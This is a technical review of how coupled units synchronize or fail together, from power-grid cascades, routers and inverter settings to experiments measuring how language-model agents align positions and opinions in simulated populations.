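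The cascade itself was closer to the model of thresholds with imitation. Each plant disconnected when the voltage at its own equipment exceeded a limit, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the others. This feedback acted through a shared state and didn't require the plants to be in any particular phase. Bialek notes that some plants disconnected while the transmission lines were still below 435 kilovolts, because protective devices measure the voltage inside the plant, which can differ from the voltage that operators see.

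Albustami and Taha propose to predict such cascades by calculating whether a disconnection or switching action would push the voltage at any protective device above its limit before the controls can respond. They tested the method on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduces the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, and it flagged every event that caused further disconnections within the devices' response time. They designed the method after the blackout, so its ability to predict a new cascade is still unproven. It requires each plant's voltage limit and the effect of each disconnection on the voltage elsewhere, neither of which appears in the swing equation.

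## Devices and programs set alike that acted at once

### Routers that reset one another's timers

In 1988, routers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory synchronized by accident. Routers forward data between computer networks, and each of these sent the others a routine message every 120 seconds about the routes it had stored. Within hours of a restart, they were all sending their messages at the same time.

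Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, explain how this can happen. In their model, each router repeats three steps:

1. When its timer runs out, the router spends a time T_c preparing and sending its message.
2. If another router's message arrives during this work, the router processes it too, which takes a further T_c.
3. Only after finishing all this work does the router restart its timer, with an interval drawn at random from between T_p − T_r and T_p + T_r.

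Their main example has 20 routers, with T_p = 121 seconds, T_c = 0.11 seconds and T_r = 0.1 seconds. They chose these values to resemble the laboratory's network but did not measure them.

Suppose router B's timer runs out 0.05 seconds after router A's. Each router has two messages to process, and both finish 0.22 seconds after A's timer ran out. They then restart their timers at the same moment, forming a cluster. They stay together as long as their next random intervals differ by less than T_c.

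A single router is busy for T_c in each round, and a cluster of i routers is busy for about iT_c. The cluster therefore falls further behind the single routers each round, until it meets one and absorbs it. Larger clusters fall behind faster, so they absorb others sooner.

A cluster loses its first member if that router's timer runs out more than T_c before the next one. The probability of this in any round is

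$$\left(1-\frac{T_c}{2T_r}\right)^{i}$$

which shrinks quickly as the cluster grows. Floyd and Jacobson also give an approximate formula for the probability of gaining a member. For 20 routers, the two formulas give:

| Cluster size | Loses a member, T_r = 0.1 s | Gains a member, T_r = 0.1 s | Loses a member, T_r = 0.3 s | Gains a member, T_r = 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% | 67% | 0.2% |
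| 5 | 1.8% | 4.8% | 36% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 7.9% | 13% | 6.5% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 6.1% |

With T_r = 0.1, a pair usually breaks up, but a cluster of five is more likely to grow than to shrink. A cluster that reaches that size by chance tends to absorb all the other routers. With T_r = 0.3, a cluster needs about 14 routers before it is more likely to grow than to shrink, and clusters rarely get that large by chance. The routers therefore nearly always send their messages either at scattered times or all together. Adding routers makes clusters of every size more likely to grow, because less time separates one router's message from the next.

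Floyd and Jacobson used these probabilities to estimate how much of the time a network would spend synchronized. The share rose from almost none to almost all at about nine routers with T_r = 0.11, and at about 22 with T_r = 0.3. Adding a single router could therefore push a network from one state to the other. The threshold does not predict when a network will change state. Two simulations of the main example differed only in their random draws. In one, all 20 routers synchronized within about a day, while in the other, clusters of up to five formed and broke up again.

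In this case, Floyd and Jacobson could compute a threshold from coupling and diversity in software. The coupling comes from T_c and the number of routers. The routers all have the same average interval, so independent randomness takes the place of diversity, as noise does in Kuramoto's model. But Floyd and Jacobson call their calculation "explanatory rather than predictive", because the average times it gave were two or three times as long as those in their simulations. They also made the calculation after seeing real routers synchronize. A 1988 specification for one routing protocol had already mentioned the tendency to synchronize and suggested, as one remedy, adding a small random amount to the timer, without saying how much.

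Over a wide range of settings, clusters break up quickly if the random variation in the interval between messages (T_r) is at least ten times the time needed to process a message (T_c). A simpler rule is to draw every interval from between half and one and a half times the average. At the research centre Xerox PARC, where routers took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, Floyd and Jacobson calculated that they needed at least a second of randomness.

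Engineers could instead make each router restart its timer immediately, even if it has other work to do. This removes the coupling, but routers that start together after a power failure will stay together. Differences in the number of neighbours can also break up synchrony. A router that exchanges messages with four others that do not hear one another has more messages to process in each round than they do, so its cycle is longer.

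It is less clear how much harm synchronized routers did. In 1992, data sent from Berkeley to MIT was lost every 90 seconds because routers stopped forwarding it while they processed routing messages, but Floyd and Jacobson found no direct evidence that those messages were synchronized.

### Shared signals and identical settings

Floyd and Jacobson also mention users who fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour. These users did not influence one another's timing. Their requests coincided because they followed a shared clock and had all picked the same minute. If each had picked a minute at random, the shared clock would not have led to a peak in traffic.

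Units that do not influence one another act at the same time only if they receive the same input and respond to it in the same way. Engineers often can't change the input, but they can change the units' settings.

### The 50.2 Hz problem

Germany's small solar installations had such a common setting. Michael Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys explains that rules from 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. A high frequency indicates surplus power, so switching some generators off is a sensible response. Solar power was negligible when the rules took effect, but by 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of it, around 70% on the low-voltage network.

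The German economics ministry (BMWi) page *Grid-related ancillary services* estimates that about 9 gigawatts could switch off at once, and Döring gives a worst case of 14 gigawatts. The European grid can cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. Grid frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz during disturbances in 2003 and 2006.

The inverters all measured the grid frequency, which they also affected. Each disconnection would lower the frequency and make others less likely, unless the inverters all switched off before the frequency could respond. In the Iberian blackout, by contrast, each disconnection raised the voltage and made others more likely.

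Suppose there is a surplus of 2 gigawatts and no other controls act. If 9 gigawatts of solar power are set to switch off in equal groups at eight different frequencies, about 1.1 gigawatts switch off at each, and the surplus is gone after the second group does. If all 9 gigawatts switch off at 50.2 Hz, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 gigawatts. Identical thresholds leave no time for the stabilizing feedback in which early switch-offs reduce the surplus and prevent later ones.

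Germany introduced the retrofit with the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), the System Stability Ordinance. Where possible, technicians had to set inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Each inverter that could not do this without replacement received a fixed switch-off point between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. The ordinance required these points to be spread evenly over the affected capacity in each control area, rather than over the number of inverters, which makes sense because a large installation changes the frequency more than a small one.

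*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from FNN, a German forum on network technology, projected that the retrofit would cost 65 to 175 million euros and that about two-thirds of it would rely on staggered switch-off points. Döring counts about 400,000 installations that needed retrofitting. Technicians had finished about half by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). The trade publication pv Europe reports that all affected systems above 10 kilowatts now have new settings.

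A second shared setting was more dangerous. BMWi describes a study that found that wind, biomass and other plants with a combined capacity of 27 gigawatts would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. Each loss would push the frequency down further, so small differences between the plants' thresholds would offer less protection. The amended ordinance instead forbids these plants to disconnect automatically between 47.5 and 50.2 Hz, and staggers only their upper limits.

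Engineers in Germany computed the danger beforehand by comparing the capacity of the devices that shared one setting with the available reserve. This calculation did not require a critical coupling. According to the grid operator Swissgrid, joint simulations by European operators showed that a simultaneous switch-off at 50.2 Hz could lead to grid collapse in unfavourable conditions.

### The Blue Cut fire

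On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused short circuits on several high-voltage lines. One of these faults lasted only about 42 milliseconds and did not cut off any solar plant, but nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar generation stopped after it. In its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traced most of the loss to two settings.

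Inverters supplying about 700 megawatts disconnected because of a measurement error. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave, which led them to calculate a frequency below 57 Hz, so their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds. The grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Inverters supplying about 450 megawatts more paused because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal, and they took about two minutes to return to full output.

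More inverters would not have averaged out this error, because they all calculated the frequency from the same disturbance in much the same way. Many manufacturers had also misread the same standard, which listed 57 Hz as a point for an "instantaneous trip". They believed that a plant had to disconnect at that frequency, when it was only allowed to.

The fault was a signal shared by all the inverters. Their own effect on the grid's frequency was far too small to bring it near 57 Hz, so there is no sign that one disconnection caused another. The inverters lacked variety in how they measured frequency and how long they waited before acting on it. The manufacturer involved agreed to a five-second delay before an inverter disconnects for low frequency, which gives a brief distortion time to pass but does not add variety. The delay helps prevent disconnections caused by false readings, but a real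 drop in frequency that lasted longer than five seconds could still disconnect all the inverters together.

NERC does not describe any calculation of this danger before the fire. Once engineers knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, four of them on the day of the fire. Simulations then showed that a single fault could lower the voltage at about 7,200 megawatts of inverters to below 90%. Such losses continued after the first repairs. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* examines four in 2024, the largest of 1,046 megawatts.

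### Data centres that left the grid together

Electricity users can disconnect together too. On 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment switched the line back on several times in case the fault had cleared, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup supplies.

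Most of that load, about 1,260 megawatts, disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Many data centres switch to backup power after a set number of voltage dips within a set time, typically three within a minute. Staff then have to reconnect them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach.

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. According to the recorded times, no one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a data centre with a limit of five would not have disconnected under this rule. If the limits had ranged from three to six, the loss would have been smaller and come in stages.

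The devices responded to the same dips and used the same rule to count them. The disconnections also raised the grid's voltage to 7% above normal, but NERC does not report that this caused further disconnections. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss. They normally plan for the sudden loss of large power stations, not of consumers on this scale.

Two years later, a similar event did involve feedback. On 22 July 2026, a line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. According to the grid operator PJM, this raised the voltage, and the high voltage led data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves.)

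Each megawatt in the first wave was thus followed by about 0.37 megawatts in the second. In the threshold model with imitation, a cascade dies out if this ratio stays below 1. But the ratio from one event does not reliably predict the ratio in the next, because it depends on how many data centres have limits just above the voltage that the first wave produces.

This time, NERC had already warned of such losses in January 2025 and asked grid planners to calculate how large they could become, but neither NERC nor PJM mentions an earlier estimate of the second wave. PJM expects mandatory rules in 2027 on how long data centres must stay connected through a disturbance.

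Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that data centres disconnect together because the industry copied its designs from site to site. He adds that each data centre records such an event as a success, since its computers keep running. Testing one site at a time would therefore not reveal the problem.

### Retrying after a failure

Programs that ask a server for something usually try again if they get no answer. In an early version of Sprite, an operating system for networked computers, each client program checked with the file server every 30 seconds. Floyd and Jacobson report that when the server recovered from a failure or a busy period, a number of clients began their recovery procedures together. Their time limits then expired together, which delayed the recovery substantially.

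Suppose a server that can answer 100 requests a second comes back after a failure, and 1,500 clients contact it at the same time. Each client times out after 5 seconds, by which time the server has answered 500. If the other 1,000 all wait exactly 30 seconds and try again, half of them fail again. But if each waits a random time between 0 and 30 seconds, their requests arrive at about 33 a second, and the server can answer them all.

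The clients cannot observe one another. The server's failure is at first a shared signal, but the clients' retries then overload the server and cause further failures, creating feedback through a shared state. The clients' waiting times lack diversity. Floyd and Jacobson mention no calculation that predicted the problem in Sprite, though a rough one would have needed only the number of clients, their waiting time and the server's capacity.

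Random delay spreads requests out but does not reduce their number. If 6,000 clients retried within 30 seconds, they would send an average of 200 requests a second, twice what the server can answer, so they would also need to wait longer. Clients can double their wait after each failure, but those that failed together would also retry together unless part of the wait were random.

The random delays must be independent, like the noise in Kuramoto's model. Copies of a program that start their random-number generators from the same value all draw the same delay.

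## Language-model agents placed on a circle

Engineers could look up the frequency at which a solar inverter would switch off, but nobody can look up how a language model will respond to other agents. Researchers have to measure it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Same physical state, different collective dynamics*, did this for agents that move around a circle as Kuramoto's oscillators do. (A revised version has the title *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*.)

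### Seventeen agents with three possible moves

At every step, a program tells each of 17 agents where the other 16 are relative to it, and the agent chooses to advance, stay or move back. The program then moves all the agents at once:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+\omega_i+K f_i(t)$$

Here x is an agent's position in radians, and f is +1, 0 or −1 depending on the agent's choice. The natural increment ω, which replaces the natural frequency, is the distance an agent moves at every step regardless of its choice. The 17 increments are evenly spaced from −0.05 to 0.05. Without coupling, the fastest agent gains almost 6° on the slowest at each step, and more than one and a half turns in a run of 100 steps.

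The team tested step lengths K of 0.08 (about 5°), 0.15 (about 9°), 0 and −0.15. A negative K moves agents opposite to the direction they choose.

The agents have no memory and are not given K or their own increment. Their prompt sets no goal, but it asks for a "social correction", which might lead a model to approach the others. The models were GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small. For each coupling, the team drew six random starting states and used the same six with every description and both models.

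The program can describe the others' positions in three ways, all based on the same count of agents in 24 bins of 15° each:

- Moments are six numbers: the average cosine and sine of the others' relative positions, and the same averages for the doubled and tripled angles. The first pair gives the average arrow that pulls on each unit in Kuramoto's model.
- Bin centres are a histogram. The agent reads the share of the others in each bin, next to the angle at the middle of the bin.
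- Bin intervals are the same 24 shares, with the two edges of each bin in place of its centre.

### Opposite results in two models

Ezaki and colleagues counted a run as aligned if r was at least 0.9 at the end. The table gives the average r over the last 20 recorded states, followed by the number of aligned runs. The last row is a calculation explained below.

| Model and description | K = 0.08 | K = 0.15 |
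|---|---|---|
| GPT, moments | 0.999 (6 of 6) | 0.996 (6 of 6) |
| GPT, bin centres | 0.73 (0 of 6) | 0.76 (0 of 6) |
| GPT, bin intervals | 0.38 (0 of 6) | 0.50 (0 of 6) |
| Claude, moments | 0.60 (0 of 6) | 0.63 (0 of 6) |
| Claude, bin centres | 0.86 (2 of 6) | 0.99 (6 of 6) |
| Claude, bin intervals | 0.95 (5 of 6) | 0.99 (6 of 6) |
| Sine interaction, calculated | 0.90 | 0.98 |

GPT agents always aligned when they read moments and never when they read a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse at K = 0.15. GPT agents that read bin intervals often stayed in two opposed groups.

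At K = 0, the positions were identical under all three descriptions, although the agents' choices differed. The differences at positive K therefore came from those choices, not from the starting states or the program. At K = −0.15, GPT populations stayed disordered while the agents kept moving.

Six starting states is a small sample. For GPT, the probability that all six comparisons would point the same way by chance is 1 in 32, and the team made four such sets of comparisons without adjusting for their number. The Claude result is statistically stronger, with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under random relabelling of the descriptions, and the team checked its direction on four more starting states. The contrast between 0 in 6 and 6 in 6 is hard to dismiss in either model, but it comes from one group size and one set of increments.

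### The calculated threshold

Ezaki and colleagues do not calculate a critical coupling, so the estimates here are this report's. If the agents' average response were the sine function in Kuramoto's model, the critical coupling for a uniform spread of increments with half-width 0.05 would be 4 × 0.05/π, or about 0.064. With 17 evenly spaced increments, all the agents could lock at couplings from about 0.067. Both positive couplings are above these values, so every population should have aligned, whatever description the agents read.

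This test is weak at K = 0.08. With a sine interaction, r would settle at 0.90, right at the criterion for alignment. A small r would take about 60 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7, so a run of 100 steps might end too soon. At K = 0.15, the same growth would take about 16 steps and r would settle at 0.98, so lack of time probably doesn't explain why some populations failed to align there.

Step length does not explain the failures either. Because f lies between −1 and 1, the choices can change an agent's average speed by at most K. If K were below 0.05, no choices could keep all 17 agents together, but both tested values are higher, so the agents that failed to align could have aligned by choosing differently.

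The comparison is also limited because the three possible actions can keep agents much closer together than oscillators with a sine response. These oscillators stay slightly apart even when locked, while agents can take a full step to correct even a tiny distance. If positions are scattered evenly within one step on either side of the average, r is 0.999 at K = 0.08 and 0.996 at K = 0.15, which are the values that GPT agents reached with moments.

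The experiment tested only two positive couplings and included no runs in which K rose and then fell, so it cannot locate a threshold, show whether order appears gradually or abruptly, or detect hysteresis. It shows, however, that K and the spread of increments are not enough to predict alignment.

### The same state in different words

Agents in a running population soon face different states because their earlier choices have moved them. To separate the effect of the description from that of the state, Ezaki and colleagues showed GPT 48 states from the GPT runs, each 32 times under each of the three descriptions. They compared the probabilities of the three actions using total-variation distance, the smallest share of responses that would have to change to make two sets of probabilities equal.

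The average distance between descriptions was 0.34, compared with 0.09 when the team measured the same description twice. Even the two histograms, which contain the same 24 shares, differed by 0.29. Changing the description also changed Claude's and Gemini's choices on these states, though the team did not run populations of Gemini agents.

GPT's probabilities also depended on layout and surrounding text. Arranging the six moments as a table changed the probabilities by 0.15 on average, but had no effect in 27 of the 48 states. Adding irrelevant text after the numbers changed the probabilities by 0.41, more than switching to a histogram did on average. The added text lengthened the prompt and also moved the numbers further from its end, so it is unclear from this test which change mattered. In further tests with histograms, the effect did not simply grow with the difference in length. Printing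 each bin's angle next to its share seemed to matter more, but the team found this only in a later analysis.

A developer who tidies up a prompt could therefore change how strongly agents influence one another, without touching K or replacing the model.

### Measured response curves

The counterpart of a firefly's phase response curve is an agent's average choice when the others are at a known angle. Ezaki and colleagues placed an artificial group with a single peak at 36 different angles δ from the agent and fitted the average action with waves:

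$$g(\delta)=a_0+\sum_{m=1}^{6}\left[a_m\sin(m\delta)+b_m\cos(m\delta)\right]$$

A positive a₁ means that the agent tends to move towards the group, as in Kuramoto's model. The coefficient b₁ shifts the angle at which the agent switches between advancing and moving back.

The team also varied how tightly the group was packed, from an r of about 0.70 to 0.96. In Kuramoto's model, a tighter group pulls harder but in the same direction. But for GPT agents that read bin centres, a₁ was positive when the group was loose and negative when it was tight. A population with this response could draw together and then stop, which fits its final r of about 0.75. With bin intervals and a tight group, GPT's response had two peaks around the circle and little overall direction, which fits the opposed groups. With moments, GPT agents always acted and moved towards the group.

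GPT's response to moments was also very steep. The agent nearly always stayed where it was when 16 others stood in two opposite groups of eight, but it moved 99% of the time when the groups were nine and seven. If agents in a nearly disordered population respond this sharply, the pull on them does not shrink with r as it does in Kuramoto's model, so 0.064 would be the wrong threshold for them.

For Claude, a₁ was positive with every description and every group, yet the agents that read moments did not align. An agent that always takes a full step towards the group has an a₁ of 4/π, about 1.27, and a b₁ of 0. With histograms, Claude's a₁ was between 1.23 and 1.28. With moments and a tight group, a₁ was about 1.0 and b₁ about 0.77. Together these give a response of size 1.26, almost the same as that of the full-step agent, but shifted by about 38°.

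With such a shift, an agent advances even when the group is slightly behind it, so every agent in a tight cluster would advance by a full step. Equal steps do not change the distances between agents, so the natural increments would pull the cluster apart. A smooth sine with the same shift would still let all 17 agents lock at K = 0.15, with an r of about 0.98, because agents at slightly different angles would receive slightly different corrections. The shift therefore probably breaks up the cluster only in combination with the all-or-nothing response.

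Ezaki and colleagues call the shift a candidate explanation and have not tested it in a running population. They measured Claude's curves in September 2026, when they already knew that its populations had behaved differently from GPT's in July, and the provider may have changed the model in between. The size of the shift also doesn't predict which of the two histograms produces more alignment. The shift was larger with bin intervals (about 14°) than with bin centres (about 3°), but at K = 0.08 more populations aligned with bin intervals.

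### Replacing the agents with a fitted model

One run requires 1,700 calls to a language model. Ezaki and colleagues therefore tried to replace GPT with surrogates, statistical models that predict the probabilities of the three actions from a numerical summary of the other agents' positions. They fitted one surrogate for each description.

All three surrogates predicted GPT's choices reasonably well for artificial states that the team had left out of the fitting. But when a surrogate drives a population, its choices produce the states it must respond to next. Before running any populations, the team checked whether the fitting data included states like these and whether GPT had responded to them consistently.

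Only the surrogate for moments passed. For bin centres, none of the 36 test states had adequate support in the data, often because GPT stayed put in one state but acted in similar ones. For bin intervals, about 5% of 1,430 states had adequate support. All 1,430 had exact matches in the data, but for most of them GPT's responses to neighbouring states disagreed too much. The numerical summary may omit something that affects GPT's responses, or the responses may be too noisy.

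For some states taken from running populations, the surrogate for moments predicted that agents would stay put as much as 24% of the time, although GPT had always acted in those states. The team revised the surrogate to treat exactly balanced states separately, then made no further changes before comparing it with 44 new GPT runs at new couplings, with 9 or 17 agents. The revised version predicted average activity and final order better than the first, but the average error in final r fell by only 0.013 and some individual predictions got worse.

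This is the closest anyone has come to computing the behaviour of such a population before running it, and it worked for one model with one description. Measuring agents on artificial states alone was not enough, because finding the error also required data from running populations. The team did not build a surrogate for Claude.

### Equations without language models

*Synchronization Dynamics of Heterogeneous, Collaborative Multi-Agent AI Systems*, by Chiranjit Mitra, treats an agent's phase as its progress on a task and its natural frequency as its processing speed, without measuring either. Each agent also has an amplitude, which represents its workload or importance and determines how strongly it influences others. Phases attract one another through the sine of their differences, as in Kuramoto's model, and amplitudes change through the cosine of the same differences.

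Mitra simulated 10 agents that all influence one another and 81 agents in a hierarchical network. In the main example with 10 agents, the coupling is 5 and the natural frequencies have a standard deviation of 0.5. These agents synchronize, as expected, since Kuramoto's formula for a Gaussian spread gives a critical coupling of only 0.8.

The paper's measure of order also makes the effect of coupling hard to interpret, because it multiplies each agent's arrow by its amplitude. Stronger coupling raises the amplitudes, so the measure would keep rising even if the phases were already perfectly aligned. The paper gives the measure's range as 0 to 1, but by its own equations, 10 aligned agents with these settings would each reach an amplitude of about 2.4, and the measure would also be about 2.4.

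Simulations like these can show how agents would behave if they followed the equations, for example how a hierarchy would affect the onset of synchronization. But the curves that Ezaki and colleagues measured differ from a sine in several ways, and those differences vary between GPT and Claude. Progress on a task is also an odd choice of phase, because an agent that finishes does not normally return to the beginning.

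### Agents told to synchronize

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave language models an explicit synchronization task in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*. Their benchmark, SwarmBench, places agents on a square grid, each with a light that it can switch on or off. The group scores a point when all the lights are in the same state, but only if that state is the opposite of the one that last scored. To keep scoring, the agents must alternate between all on and all off.

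Each agent sees the five-by-five square of cells around it and remembers the last five rounds. It can send nearby agents a short anonymous message, which they receive in the next round. Ruan and colleagues tested thirteen models from 2025 or earlier, with five runs of up to 100 rounds each. Scores on this task varied widely between models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did especially well. Agents generally did better with a five-by-five view than with a three-by-three view.

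These scores measure how well a model can follow an instruction to coordinate when it has little information. They are weaker evidence of whether agents would synchronize without being asked. SwarmBench has no equivalent of the coupling strength K, since widening the view changes both how many others an agent sees and how much text it has to interpret. The score is also all or nothing, so a round with fifteen matching lights out of sixteen scores no higher than one with eight. If agents in every group independently chose the right state 95% of the time, a group of 12 would be unanimous in 54% of rounds and a group of 16 in 44%. In the experiments, however, groups of 12 did worse than smaller and larger ones, so group size must also have affected the agents' choices.

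A high score also doesn't prove that the agents were influencing one another. Once all the lights match, agents that switch every round will score every time, even if they ignore their neighbours. They can also tell that the lights match from the score and other progress indicators in the prompt, without looking at their neighbours. Hiding the neighbours, the messages and the score after the agents score their first point would show how much of the later synchronization depends on this information.

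## Language-model agents that see one another's choices

Agents that choose between two options are easier to study than agents on a circle, because a single number, the majority's margin m, describes the population's state. If an agent's choice depends only on m, researchers can measure how one agent responds to m and calculate from that what a whole population will do.

### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, introduced this kind of measurement for language models. They gave each agent one of two opinions at random, with no reason to prefer either. Agents then took turns seeing a list of all the others' current opinions and choosing again. With 50 agents and about ten choices each, populations of Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while populations of Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never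 did.

These models differ in how steeply an agent's choice follows the margin. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing A fitted the S-shaped tanh curve for noisy, unbiased choices, so a single number, the majority force β, described each model. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went slightly against small majorities.

A lasting majority requires a β above 1, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia were interested in unanimity, which requires more. When all the others support A, an agent still picks B with a probability of about e^(−2β). A population of N agents then contains about Ne^(−2β) dissenters on average, so it will often be unanimous only if this number is below one, which means

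$$\beta>\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

The required β rises from 2.0 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000, but the measured β of most models fell as the list of agents grew longer. A model's critical group size is the size at which its β drops to the required value. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the requirement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

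In one simulation, 150 Llama agents split into two camps whenever they failed to agree, and each camp then faced a new decision. The camps kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, as one group of 25 did.

The critical size rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison with humans in the paper's title is less well supported, because it uses an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, which did not come from testing people on this task.

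### The dispute over a critical group size

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that the critical size arises because models fail to read long lists of opinions correctly. Itkin, an independent researcher, tested six models with the original prompt. The agents always followed a three-to-one majority, however long the list was. Weak majorities lost their effect in long lists for some models, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed them at every group size. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9, while β fell as the group grew for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. When Itkin added the total for each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's β no longer fell.

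This explanation is complicated by a control experiment in which Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and it did as well with long lists as with short ones. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia also found no major effect of list length in simple counting tasks. GPT-4o could apparently find the majority in a long list when asked to, but made less use of it when asked for an opinion. The totals may have helped by drawing attention to the majority rather than supplying information the model lacked. Itkin acknowledges that the extra sentence also changed the prompt's length and emphasis, and did not test these effects separately.

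The two papers also define the critical size differently. Itkin defines it as the size at which β falls to 1, so DeepSeek agents with a constant β of 1.9 have no critical size. Under the other paper's unanimity criterion, these agents have a critical size of about 45. A much larger population would almost never be unanimous, but about 97% of it would support the same option at any given time. Lockstep requires only most of a population to agree, so Itkin's definition is more relevant here. By that definition, GPT-4o's critical size is about 900 agents instead of 80, though Itkin does not claim that the absolute values are accurate.

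Newer measurements suggest that β need not fall as groups grow. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) tested three models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500 agents. On three political topics, β stayed about the same or rose with group size, while the agents' own bias h tended to shrink. Newer models may handle long lists better, but the task was also different, since the earlier experiments used options without content. If β does not fall, large populations are at least as likely to align as small ones.

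### Predicting which majorities persist

The main experiment in the 2026 study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as gun control versus gun rights and coffee versus tea. For each combination of model and pair, De Marzo and colleagues recorded how often a single agent chose the first opinion at different margins in a group of 50. They fitted β and h to these responses, and the tanh curve fitted almost all the combinations well.

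The curves hardly changed when the team varied the sampling temperature between 0.1 and 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so part of the randomness in the agents' choices may come from the prompts, in which the program renamed the agents and reordered the list every time. That randomness would remain even if the model always gave its most probable answer.

In the theory of noisy choices, a majority can persist for the option that agents lean against only if the bias is below a limit, h_c. The bias was within this limit for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% with GPT-5 mini.

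One pair within the limit for Gemma was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Populations that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. If 70% supported biological sex at the start, some populations stayed with it and others switched. If 90% did, nearly all stayed. But Gemma populations always returned from a majority for fossil fuels to renewable energy, and no wrong majority persisted in Llama 3.1 8B populations on the gender question.

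To test the limit more widely, the team picked 20 opinion pairs at random for each model. They started ten populations per pair with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. These majorities generally persisted for pairs within the limit and dissolved for pairs outside it. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no error rate. The curve kept its shape under five different wordings of the prompt, but β and h changed enough that some pairs could cross the limit.

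This is probably the closest anyone has come to predicting how a population of language-model agents behaves from a few parameters. The prediction uses two numbers taken from single agents' responses, and the team did not adjust either to fit the populations. In the experiments on a circle, by contrast, Ezaki and colleagues had to revise their fitted model after seeing data from running populations.

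The design also made success more likely. The agents had no memory or lasting names and exchanged no arguments. Apart from the random names and order, the number of supporters on each side determined what an agent read. One agent's response curve therefore contained everything that could affect the population. The test shows that two numbers summarize this curve well enough, and that a theory for infinite populations works for 50 agents. Agents that remember earlier rounds or try to persuade one another might behave differently. The agents were also copies of one model with the same prompt, so they differed only through randomness in their choices. The team did not raise the coupling gradually to check whether order appears at β = 1.

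### Tipping points and hysteresis

De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether a temporary push could change a population permanently. They added 35 stubborn agents, who always supported biological sex classification, to 50 Gemma agents. The 50 switched to that option and stayed with it after the stubborn agents left. In the same experiment on energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

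The team then started with 30 stubborn supporters of one option, reduced their number to zero, added stubborn supporters of the other option until there were 30, and then reversed the sequence. The 50 ordinary agents switched abruptly, and at different points in the two directions, which is hysteresis. The coupling between agents stayed the same, while the outside push from the stubborn supporters varied, like the signal in the threshold model with imitation.

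Across models and opinion pairs, the average switching points were close to those calculated from β and h, though individual pairs fell above or below them. In some cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the population were enough to cause the switch.

The experiment may have exaggerated the hysteresis by measuring too soon after each change in the number of stubborn agents. The program made 50 updates before it began measuring. If each update was one agent's choice, as in the rest of the study, about a third of the ordinary agents had not chosen again by then. Such a lag produces a gap between the results for adding and removing stubborn agents even in a population with only one stable state. The lasting switch after the 35 stubborn agents left is therefore better evidence than the hysteresis that two states were stable.

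De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, which may not represent the population. A small group that posts more often than others could therefore tip the population even if the group has fewer members than the calculation suggests it needs.

### Agents with different personas

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, added lasting differences between agents and let them exchange arguments. They ran more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. In some communities, agents judged political statements, each with a persona based on a real person's profile. In others, agents answered two-choice mathematics questions, and each had seen the worked solution to a different problem. Over eight rounds, agents sent their neighbours in a network short messages giving their position and one reason for it. The program told each agent which messages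 came from friendly connections and which from unfriendly ones.

The team fitted a model in which agent i chooses the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x_i)), where

$$x_i=g_i+b_F S_F+b_U S_U$$

S_F is the sum of the opinions of the agent's friendly neighbours, counted as +1 or −1, and S_U is the same sum for unfriendly neighbours. The weights b_F and b_U measure how strongly each kind of neighbour attracts the agent. The agent's own leaning, g_i, is similar to the bias h but differs between agents. The team estimated it from numerical representations of the persona and the question, which requires many more fitted parameters than a model with only β and h.

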